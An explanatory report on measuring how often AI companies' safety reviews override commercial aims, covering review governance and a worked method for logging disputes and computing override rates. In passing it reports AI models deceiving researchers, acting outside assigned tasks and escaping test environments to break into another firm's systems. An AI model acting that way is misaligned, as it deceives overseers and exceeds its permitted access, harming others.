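# How Often Safety Reviews Override Commercial Priorities at AI Companies, and How to Measure It

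## What is a safety review, and when does it override a commercial aim?

In a safety review at an AI company, people whose job is to find risks assess a planned product or model before the company decides whether to go ahead with it. Companies run these reviews because a model that writes good software can also write malware, and a model that acts on its own can do harm that nobody asked for. If the findings conflict with the commercial priority, meaning what the product team wants for revenue, growth, engagement or launch date, someone has to decide which takes precedence.

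Many large developers have written rules for deciding when safety concerns should stop a release. The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, and nine of them had set conditions under which they would halt a release. Outsiders can learn from these policies who may stop a product, but companies rarely disclose how often anyone does.

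### One launch, from proposal to decision

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and expected the new version to be much better at handling tasks without human help. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and tried to act outside the tasks they set it.

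OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) that the company plans to release. Under the framework, the people who want to release the model start the review process. Before release, staff run automated tests on it for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders from several departments.

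The SAG judges whether the model has crossed OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" threshold, or asks for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the protections they plan. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or find them too weak and recommend stronger ones or a different form of release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, receives the recommendation, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision, though only the board can reverse it.

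The framework contains no appeal procedure. A SAG member or product manager who loses the argument can only hope that the board takes an interest. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the policy or ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the SAG and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their side of the dispute, but if they are right, any count of objections would miss those that reviewers were too nervous to raise.

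For GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders know the outcome and some of the test findings. OpenAI said in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The EconoTimes summary doesn't name anyone who asked for the hold or argued against it.

### Advising, approving and vetoing

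Reviewers can hold three kinds of power, which companies' descriptions tend to blur. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore. An approver must sign off before a launch can go ahead, so an approver who does nothing blocks it. Someone with a veto can stop a launch, but it goes ahead if they do nothing. The difference between approval and veto power matters most when reviewers are busy or badly informed.

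The SAG advises OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles any disagreement inside the group. The framework commits the SAG to recommending steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible management but also encourages the group to ask for less. The basic process predates this version of the framework. At an international summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) also said that the SAG recommends, leadership decides and the board oversees.

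OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has something closer to a veto, and its power has grown. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI restructured a year later. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its nonprofit parent kept control of the new for-profit company, and Delaware's attorney general set her own conditions. According to WGMD's reprint of the Delaware statement, *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

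Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) interprets these terms as giving the nonprofit "approval rights" over safety decisions. The Delaware wording looks more like a veto, because the committee may step in but does not have to approve each launch. The committee needs good information to use a veto well, and under the 2024 arrangement it hears about safety tests from company leadership, whose decisions it may need to reverse, though it can demand further reports. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has declined to say whether it has ever halted a release.

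Its independence is also open to question. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the nonprofit had one year to seat at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not also sit on the for-profit board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026, but critics at *OpenAI Report Card* point out that nine of eleven directors still serve on both boards. Below board level, the separation between safety reviewers and developers has also weakened. According to Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), the head of safety was reportedly leaving in July 2026, and the company planned to replace the role with an executive in charge of both research and safety. An executive responsible for both can resolve a conflict between them alone, which may leave no dispute to record.

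OpenAI has since described what sounds like an approval step. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three stages (research, use by staff and public release) and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the SAG may check the decisions at each stage, under the SSC's oversight. How much this requirement constrains the company depends on who decides whether a model has passed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has a similar rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for who makes that decision, and that framework allows the chief executive to accept the remaining risk.

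Three other large developers divide the work differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three among the companies with conditions for halting both release and development. The descriptions below cover the 2025 versions of their policies.

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the decision to its chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, before going ahead.
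- At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds waits until an internal governance body judges the safety case, the written argument that the release is safe enough, to be adequate.
- At Microsoft, staff send their test results and a recommendation to the executives who run its AI governance programme, and those executives or their delegates make the final decision.

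Anthropic's officer and Google DeepMind's governance body have the power to approve decisions, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has to persuade the person who decides. Reviewers at OpenAI therefore usually prevail by convincing the chief executive, while those at Google DeepMind can prevail by withholding approval. Comparisons of override counts across companies have to account for this difference.

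### What counts as an override

Suppose a company plans an AI assistant that can pay a user's bills. The company's safety reviewers worry that fraudsters could trick the assistant into sending them money.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material change | A block, a delay, or an alteration that affects who gets the product, what it does, when it ships or what it earns | Reviewers ask the company to ship the assistant without payments to new recipients |
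| Contested case | A decision in which reviewers asked for a material change and the product team opposed it | The head of product objects that this feature is the main selling point |
| Override | A contested case that ends the reviewers' way | The chief executive sides with the reviewers and removes the feature |
| Overruled objection | A contested case that ends the product team's way | The chief executive accepts the risk and ships the feature |

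Now suppose the reviewers also notice that the assistant sometimes pays the same bill twice, and the engineers fix it that afternoon. This may be the most useful thing the review achieves, but it isn't an override, because nobody wanted double payments or gave anything up to get rid of them. It still isn't an override if the fix takes three weeks and the product team agrees to wait. The delay makes the change material, but there was no disagreement. Agreed fixes have to stay out of the count because they are so common that a company could report hundreds of safety changes a year even if its reviewers had never lost it a sale.

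A case counts as an override, even without a veto, if the SAG persuades a reluctant chief executive or the chief executive backs the reviewers against the product team. It also counts if leadership sides with the product team and the SSC then halts the release. The case is awkward when the chief executive is pushing for the launch, because under OpenAI's framework the chief executive would then be both a party to the dispute and its judge. A log that lists only "product" and "safety" as the sides would not record this conflict.

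GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much an outsider needs to know before using these terms. OpenAI planned to launch the model in October and did not, which was a material change. It is less clear whether this was a block or a delay, because OpenAI later said it needed more time but had published risk ratings for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was an override, because that depends on whether anyone responsible for the product still wanted to ship it after reading the test results.

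### Why motives are hard to separate

There is good reason to suspect that safety concerns did not override a commercial aim when OpenAI cancelled the launch. A model that ignores instructions, deceives its users and opens things it has no permission to open is dangerous, but it is also a bad product that business customers would not want. A purely commercial company might have cancelled the same launch on the same day, with an identical announcement.

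Delays are harder still to read. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its next model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, as 日本時事新聞 reported. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company pointed to two developments at once. In July its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. (Two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed that rating, its first at that level, and said that the model needed stronger safeguards.)

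Both are safety reasons, and there is no need to doubt that they counted, but other considerations pointed the same way. OpenAI faced legal risk and had a reputation to repair after its software broke into another firm. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped their test environments, EconoTimes reported. The supply of computing power may also have mattered. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI did not say when its largest run would resume. A company short of chips could postpone a large training run for lack of hardware and, without quite lying, call the delay a safety measure. No evidence suggests that OpenAI did so, but an outsider would have trouble telling if it had.

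Under the Delaware terms, directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only its mission when they deal with safety and security issues, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the two attorneys general won. It may also be the hardest to check, because compliance depends on directors' motives. A director who votes to release a risky model can say that the mission requires wide access to AI, and one who votes to hold it back may be thinking of the lawsuit.

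The definitions in the table avoid part of this problem because they refer to things people did. The reviewers asked for a change, the product team opposed it, and someone decided. A written record can establish all of that, but not why the reviewers won. A chief executive may side with them because the risk is serious, because the legal department happened to agree with them, or because the launch was going to be delayed anyway, and each of these cases would count as an override.

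Suppose a company announced that its reviewers had won nine contested cases in the past year. That would show that reviewers sometimes get what they ask for over the product team's objections, which is already more than most companies disclose. But an outsider could not tell from the count alone whether the company gives up large revenues for safety, or whether its product teams keep proposing reckless things and lose only when little revenue is at stake.

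## What do AI companies publish about the results of their reviews?

Large AI companies publish much more about how they review products than about what the reviews change. For example, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features (those that produce text, images or other content) between July 2025 and June 2026. The body of the report does not give the number of reviews that ended in a refusal, a delay or a change to the product.

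### Microsoft's totals

At Microsoft, a product goes to Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include a system that prioritises access to healthcare and cameras in public places that could restrict the right to assemble. Its Office of Responsible AI advises the teams that build these products. Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, and roughly a quarter of them arrived in the latest year.

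That growth could mean that Microsoft is building riskier products, that its staff have become better at referring them, or that it now makes more AI products. It is weak evidence of how strict the reviewers are, because a team that approved everything would also have seen its caseload grow.

Microsoft breaks the Sensitive Use cases down by subject. More than 30% involved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and nearly 30% were custom projects for particular customers. Of the custom projects, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. An outsider can work out that Microsoft reviewed roughly 28 custom healthcare projects in a year, but not whether it turned any down. Since Microsoft can sort its cases this finely, it could probably also sort them by result, although it may record results as written advice that is harder to count.

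Microsoft publishes results for problems found after release. Its Security Response Center, which investigates reported flaws, received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft did not confirm a problem in about two in five of these cases. It classified 28% as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and it could not reproduce another 4.5%. It does not publish equivalent figures for reviews before release, such as the share of products that passed unchanged. One likely reason is that flaws found after release are often reported by outside researchers, who can complain in public if Microsoft ignores their reports, whereas usually only Microsoft's own staff know when it shelves a product before launch.

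### Three descriptions of the same 2,500

Calculating how often reviewers prevail requires knowing the total number of cases. Microsoft's figure of nearly 2,500 might serve as that total, but the company describes it differently in different parts of the report.

| Microsoft's description | What the total would contain | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release reviews that it conducted | Every product that went through review, whatever happened next | Products that teams withdrew before the review |
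| Releases that it assessed | On a strict reading, products that shipped | Products that reviewers stopped |
| Cases that teams submitted for expert guidance | Everything sent in, perhaps including withdrawn and repeated cases | Products that teams never submitted |

These may be loose descriptions of a single list, and the differences hardly matter in a general account of the company's work, but they can greatly change an override rate, meaning overrides divided by all reviewed decisions. Suppose that teams submitted 2,500 products and withdrew 300 of them after experts advised against going ahead. The other 2,200 reached a decision, and reviewers blocked 22 of those over the product team's objections. The override rate would be 1%. If the company counted only releases, the total would leave out the 22 blocked products. A count of products stopped at any point would include the withdrawals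 as well, giving 322 out of 2,500, or about 13%.

Microsoft also does not report how many of the 2,500 cases experts examined closely and how many were handled mostly automatically. It has simplified the process so that employees answer a few factual questions and a tool assigns the requirements that fit the product's risk level. This is a reasonable way to keep experts free for difficult cases when there are around ten cases every working day, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks. But if most of the cases were routine, even a very assertive review team would have a low override rate.

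Adding the two totals could also count some products twice. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, went through a Sensitive Use review because of what it can do without supervision. It is also a generative AI product, so it may appear in both.

### Case studies and rules

Several case studies in Microsoft's report describe changes that the totals leave out. One covers MAI-Image-1, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The team first tested it without filters and found that it could produce some harmful images, especially when users disguised their requests. The team then turned on filters for requests and pictures, tested them, and added detectors for borderline cases. In a final child safety check, the team found that the model sometimes put children in pictures when nobody had explicitly asked for them. Microsoft made the filter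 stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

The last step made the product less useful, since users would sometimes not get a picture they were entitled to. It was probably a material change, but Microsoft doesn't say whether anyone responsible for the product opposed it. Microsoft attributes the work to "the team", so the request may have come from the developers rather than reviewers.

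The other case studies have the same limitation. Copilot Cowork's developers required users to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless their original instructions already allowed it. Microsoft also released the agent to a limited group in March 2026, about three months before its general release. Copilot Health answers medical questions using people's own health records. Its reviewers and product team worried that answers might rely on poor sources or lack important details about the patient. The developers drew on more credible sources and made the product ask follow-up questions, and in May they opened it to selected adults in the United States.

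These are useful accounts of how a review can improve a product, but the products all reached users. Microsoft describes no comparable case in which a review ended with the company abandoning the product. A reader can't tell whether that is because there were none or because companies seldom write case studies about products they didn't launch.

Some of Microsoft's rules should produce refusals. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary submission to an international reporting scheme, distinguishes Sensitive Uses from "restricted uses", on which the company places specific limits. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment of an advanced model if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The 2026 report adds that Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application for a use in a restricted category. The report doesn't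 disclose how many proposals this rule has blocked. If staff know the rule well, they may never propose a restricted use, so a count of zero could mean that the rule is working.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) also states that the company's oversight in 2024 included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release in its own Phi family. Full coverage is useful because reviewers can't object to a product they never see. But it doesn't show how often reviews change or block a release, since a company could review every model and approve them all without changes.

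### OpenAI's confidential committee

The simplest outcome figure for OpenAI would be the number of times its Safety and Security Committee has halted a release. In an interview published in November 2025, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

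Companies have good reasons to keep parts of their reviews confidential. Committee members may speak more frankly if they know that their doubts about a model won't appear in the news, and details of a dangerous flaw could help someone exploit it. These reasons are weaker for a yearly total of stopped releases, which wouldn't reveal how to misuse a model. But at a company with only a few major releases a year, outsiders might guess which one the committee had stopped.

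Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is weaker than the Delaware attorney general's terms, which describe a power to require a halt. He may have chosen the word casually. But if the committee usually asks for delays, a count of formal halts would miss most of its influence, because leadership might agree to a delay before the committee had to insist on one. The count would also miss any request that leadership turned down.

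Despite its confidentiality, OpenAI has disclosed individual decisions, such as its hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that chooses which decisions to announce can publicise the delays that make it look careful and leave out the objections it overruled. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that OpenAI's new safety commitments could matter a great deal or could be "just the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which. A yearly count of the committee's interventions would help show which is true.

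### Grades from outside

Outside organisations also rate AI companies on safety, but their grades are not a substitute for the missing figures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the summer edition (2026), seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to plans for controlling future systems. No company received an overall grade above C+.

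Governance and accountability, the area most closely related to the influence of safety reviewers, has four indicators. One covers whether a company's legal structure allows it to put safety ahead of profit. The other three cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company makes public, how good the policy is, and whether employees can raise concerns safely in practice. Anthropic received the best grade in this area, a B, while OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, failed.

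None of the index's 37 indicators records how often reviewers stopped or changed a product, so readers can't use it to find out whether Anthropic, Google or Meta publish such counts. The index does cover their procedures. Anthropic has a public policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules and has committed to outside audits. Google DeepMind and Meta gave the institute details of their whistleblowing arrangements in a survey, but neither has published a full policy. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the company's executives. This weakens the case that Google DeepMind's approval step is strong, because reviewers who answer to executives may find it hard to refuse them approval.

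The Future of Life Institute does look for results on whistleblowing. To reach the highest level on its openness scale, a company must publish how many reports it received, what they were about and what it did in response. The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, including through annual statistics. It could apply the same standard to safety reviews without redesigning its index much, by asking companies how many objections reviewers raised and what happened to them.

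The experts considered the companies' conduct as well as their documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development on their own if they came close to certain danger levels. This is evidence of how firmly the companies hold to their commitments, but it comes from events that became public, and most review decisions don't become public.

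The grades also reflect the institute's view of what a responsible company does. One information-sharing indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another indicator records whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore follow its safety reviewers' advice every time and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. One of the seven experts is the president of Encode, whose general counsel OpenAI had subpoenaed during its legal fight with Elon Musk. The institute says that it chose experts without conflicts of interest and averaged their grades, which limits the effect of any one person.

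A second assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers only written rules. It scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which risks are acceptable, reduces them and assigns responsibility for decisions. On each criterion, a policy could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

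These scores are low partly because the standard is ambitious. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. They also gave less credit for wording such as "may consider" than for a firm commitment, and found such wording common in passages about important steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. This makes overrides hard to count, because an outsider who doesn't know who decides can't tell whether reviewers won an argument or gave advice that nobody opposed. Companies have a reason to stay vague, since California can now fine them for breaking their own published policies.

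The two assessments disagree about governance.

| Company | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | F | 16% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 25% |

Of the five companies that both studies assessed, Google DeepMind ranks third in one column and last in the other, probably because "governance" means different things in the two studies. The institute's experts looked at legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, whereas Stelling and colleagues looked for written rules on decisions, audits and oversight. Their score for Anthropic is based on a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Microsoft gets no credit in either column for publishing its review totals, because the institute did not grade it and Stelling and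 colleagues considered only its safety policy.

If two companies had identical policies, but one followed its reviewers' advice and the other regularly overruled them, neither assessment would detect the difference. Both groups of researchers acknowledge most of this problem. The Future of Life Institute notes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than its policy promises, and that their criteria assess whether a commitment exists, not how good it is.

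Their example of a broken promise is xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public document describing a model and its test results. xAI's policy had committed it to sharing such results. Outsiders could spot this because the card was supposed to be public. They usually have no such clue when a company launches a product over its reviewers' objections.

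## How could overrides be counted?

A company that wanted to count overrides would need a decision log that records what each product team proposed, what the safety reviewers recommended and what the company decided. The override rate would depend heavily on what the company enters in the log and how it sorts the entries. For example, an imaginary company completed 200 safety reviews last year, including one of the bill-paying assistant described earlier. Its reviewers won 65% of their disputes with product teams if each dispute counts equally, but 10% if disputes are weighted by the money involved.

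### Choosing the unit

The company first has to decide what counts as one case, such as a model, a feature, an experiment or a customer contract. Suppose reviewers object to nine features of a new model and also ask the company to postpone the launch. The product team opposes all ten requests, and the chief executive grants the nine small ones but refuses the delay. The reviewers' success rate is 90% if each request counts as a case, but arguably zero if the whole launch counts as one.

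Counting only models would give most companies a handful of cases a year and would leave out work such as Microsoft's custom healthcare projects. A workable compromise is to count decisions, meaning proposals that someone had to approve or refuse, and label each as a model, feature, experiment or contract so readers can separate them. Requests that arise in the same decision would count as one case.

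A count of overrides also needs a rule for repeat submissions. *Rulemaking* (2003), a report by the US General Accounting Office, measured the influence of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews agencies' draft regulations. OIRA is not a safety reviewer, and it often asked for cheaper rules, but counting its effects raises the same difficulties. The report treats each submission as a separate case because OIRA's database did, so a draft that an agency sent in twice could appear twice. At an AI company, this method would count a model that reviewers sent back twice and then approved as three cases, two of them possible overrides. It would be better to link the three submissions and count the final result once.

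### Four entries for each case

The first entry should describe the proposal as it stood before reviewers influenced it. For the assistant, it might list a planned launch on 1 March to all US customers, with payments to any recipient, and expected first-year revenue of $6 million. Without this entry, nobody can tell later how far the review changed the product.

The team has to write the entry before reviewers first see a draft, which may be long before the formal review. OIRA sometimes discussed drafts informally with agencies for weeks or months, and said it could have its greatest influence then. But it held that the duty to disclose changes covered only the formal review, which could be as short as one day. GAO pointed out that an agency could rewrite a rule at OIRA's request during the informal stage and then submit it formally, and the database would list it as unchanged. Changes that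 AI developers make on early advice from safety staff could go unrecorded in the same way. Even an early entry will not capture plans that teams drop or change before showing them to anyone because they expect objections.

GAO recommended that agencies disclose substantive changes they make at OIRA's suggestion, whatever the stage. OIRA objected that this could discourage frank discussion. GAO saw no sign of that at agencies that already disclosed such changes, but those agencies had chosen to disclose them, and others might react differently.

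The second entry is the recommendation. Before the product team replies, reviewers should write down what they want changed and the least they would accept. For the assistant, they might ask the company to remove payments to new recipients but say they would accept a limit of $50 per payment. This entry also shows who asked for a change. Among the rules GAO examined that were subject to disclosure requirements, agencies clearly identified OIRA's suggested changes in only about 62%. Some files contained several drafts with no indication of who had requested which edits. With records like these, a coder could credit the reviewers with a late fix that the product team made on its own.

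The third entry, the product team's response, makes it possible to identify contested cases. GAO classified changes by how much they mattered and who had suggested them, which is not enough to tell whether an agency resisted. Opposition can be hard to define, because product managers complain about most delays and then accept many of them. A reasonable rule is to count a team as opposed to a change if someone responsible for the product heard the reviewers' reasons and still asked to go ahead without it. The request should be in writing or in meeting minutes. A question about the evidence would not count.

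The last entry records the decision, its date and who made it. It should also record whether that person had been pushing for the launch, so that readers can identify disputes decided by someone on one side of them.

### Sorting the cases

Someone who classifies the cases, usually known as a coder, can do so by asking five questions in order.

1. Did a government, court or other outside body force the result? If so, the case goes on a separate list.
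2. Did the reviewers ask for a change? If they didn't, it is a case with no change requested.
3. Would the change they asked for be material? If it wouldn't, the case is a minor alteration.
4. Did the product team oppose it? If it didn't, the case is an agreed material change.
5. Did the decision go the reviewers' way? If it did, the case is an override, and if it didn't, it is an overruled objection.

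None of the imaginary company's 200 cases had an outside cause. Reviewers asked for no changes in 120 of them. They obtained alterations in 60, delays in 10 and blocks in 3, and the company overruled them in the remaining 7. Twelve of the alterations and all of the delays and blocks were material, for a total of 25 material changes. Product teams opposed 13 of those.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
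| No change requested | 120 |
| Minor alteration | 48 |
| Agreed material change | 12 |
| Override | 13 |
| Overruled objection | 7 |
| Total | 200 |

If reviewers asked for several changes, the coder should classify the case by the most significant one. GAO did this with OIRA's suggestions, even when the agency had made larger changes of its own.

Compromises are harder to classify. Suppose reviewers ask for an eight-week delay, say they need at least four weeks, and get two. This counts as an override if the decision is compared with the original proposal, but as an overruled objection if it is compared with the reviewers' stated minimum. The stated minimum is the better baseline, because otherwise a company could win nearly every dispute and still report a high override rate by always conceding a little. If four of the 13 overrides were compromises of this kind, the reviewers won nine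 of their 20 disputes, or 45%.

Counting withdrawals can also mislead. Agencies withdrew five of the rules GAO studied, but only one at OIRA's request. Nobody had to publish a reason for a withdrawal, so GAO relied mostly on what officials told it. An AI company should require a logged reason for every withdrawal. A withdrawal is an override if the team fought an objection and then gave up, and an agreed material change if the team accepted the objection. If the team withdrew because a customer cancelled, the reviewers had no effect.

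### From counts to rates

The counts in the table are enough to calculate the first four of the five rates. The fifth also requires the expected revenue from each contested case. In the example, the 13 overrides involved $40 million in expected revenue, and the seven overruled objections involved $360 million.

| Measure | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share changed at all | (alterations + delays + blocks) ÷ all reviewed decisions | 73 ÷ 200 | 36.5% |
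| Share materially changed | material changes ÷ all reviewed decisions | 25 ÷ 200 | 12.5% |
| Override rate | overrides ÷ all reviewed decisions | 13 ÷ 200 | 6.5% |
| Contested success rate | overrides ÷ (overrides + overruled objections) | 13 ÷ 20 | 65% |
| Revenue-weighted success rate | expected revenue in overrides ÷ expected revenue in all contested cases | $40m ÷ $400m | 10% |

The share of reviews that end in any change is the easiest measure to calculate and the least informative. OIRA's database listed changes to the rule in 322 of 642 reviews, about half. It used the same code for a corrected legal citation and a rewritten regulation, and the code didn't show who had asked for the change. GAO examined 71 of the changed rules and found that OIRA's suggestions had significantly changed 17 and had altered only the explanatory text in another 34. OIRA had suggested minor edits or nothing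 in the remaining 20. If the share of significant changes was the same across all 322, OIRA significantly changed about 12% of the rules it reviewed. This estimate is rough because GAO chose agencies with many affected rules instead of drawing a random sample.

The share materially changed excludes trivial edits, but it still counts changes that product teams agreed with alongside those they disputed. In the example, product teams accepted 12 of the 25 material changes without a dispute.

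Routine cases lower the override rate. If the imaginary company also logged 200 routine updates that nobody objected to, its override rate would fall from 6.5% to 3.25%, even though nothing about its reviewers had changed. The contested success rate would stay at 65%, which makes it more useful for comparing companies that review different amounts of routine work.

That rate depends instead on how the company records opposition. Suppose that in five of the 12 agreed changes, the product manager argued hard in conversation but put nothing in writing. Counting these as contested would give 18 overrides in 25 disputes, a success rate of 72%, and raise the override rate to 9%. Two companies with identical arguments could therefore publish different figures if only one of them records spoken objections.

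### How precise is 13 out of 20?

If the log is complete, the reviewers won exactly 65% of disputes last year. But readers will usually want to know how often reviewers tend to win, and 20 disputes are a small sample for estimating that. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express the uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

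The method in most textbooks performs badly with small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often its intervals really include the true rate. When that rate is 50%, a nominal 95% interval includes it 95.1% of the time with 17 cases but only 90.4% with 18. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either of two alternatives. One of them, the Wilson interval, has a formula that fits on one line:

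(x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± [z√n ÷ (n + z²)] × √[p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)]

Here x is the number of overrides, n is the number of contested cases, p is x divided by n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With x = 13 and n = 20, the part before the ± sign is about 0.626 and the part after it is about 0.193, so the interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The other method that Brown and colleagues recommend gives almost the same interval, 43% to 83%.

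So the company can't say with much confidence that its reviewers usually win. If they won ten of 20 disputes the following year, the interval would be 30% to 70%, and it would overlap so much with the first that the fall could easily be due to chance. To know the rate to within about seven percentage points, the company would need about 200 contested cases, and few companies are likely to have that many in a year.

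The formula also assumes that the disputes are independent and that reviewers have the same chance of winning each one. Neither assumption is quite true when the same chief executive settles most of them. A reviewer who has just lost a big dispute may pick the next one more carefully, and a new chief executive could suddenly change the odds. The interval probably understates the real uncertainty.

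### Small features and large launches

The contested success rate counts a dispute over a button the same as a dispute over a flagship model. If five of the company's 20 contested cases were model launches, and the reviewers won one of those and 12 of the 15 smaller disputes, their success rate would be 20% on launches and 80% on everything else. Publishing the two rates separately would show this difference, which the combined rate of 65% hides. But with only five launches, the Wilson interval for the launch rate would run from about 4% to 62%.

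Weighting by expected revenue summarises the same pattern in one number. The 13 overrides involved about $3 million each on average, and the seven overruled objections involved more than $50 million each. The revenue-weighted override rate is 10%, which suggests that reviewers at this company win when little money is at stake.

But one large case can dominate this rate. If a single $300 million launch accounts for most of the revenue in the overruled objections, leaving it out would raise the rate from 10% to 40%. The Wilson formula also doesn't apply, because it gives every case equal weight. The simplest precaution is to publish the rate with and without the largest case.

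The company also has to decide whether to count a product's total revenue or only the revenue it would lose by making the requested change. Suppose that $300 million launch was expected to earn that amount in a year, and reviewers had asked only for a two-week delay. If the delay did no lasting damage to sales, it would have cost about $11.5 million. If the other 19 figures already measure the cost of the requested change, replacing the $300 million with $11.5 million raises the revenue-weighted rate to 36%. The cost of the change better measures what the company was asked to give up, but it is harder to estimate than total revenue, which the team has probably already forecast.

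Weighting decisions by expected revenue gives too little weight to some important ones. A research experiment with no expected revenue would get no weight, even if it was the most dangerous proposal of the year, and a free product meant to attract users would have the same problem. The revenue-weighted rate measures how reviewers do under commercial pressure, and it should appear beside the unweighted rate instead of replacing it.

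### Who decides what is material?

The definition of a material change could include almost anything, since even rewording a warning technically changes what the product does. The company therefore needs thresholds, such as a delay of at least a week or the removal of a function listed in the team's original proposal. If it applied the one-week threshold and four of the ten delays were shorter, the share materially changed would fall from 12.5% to 10.5%.

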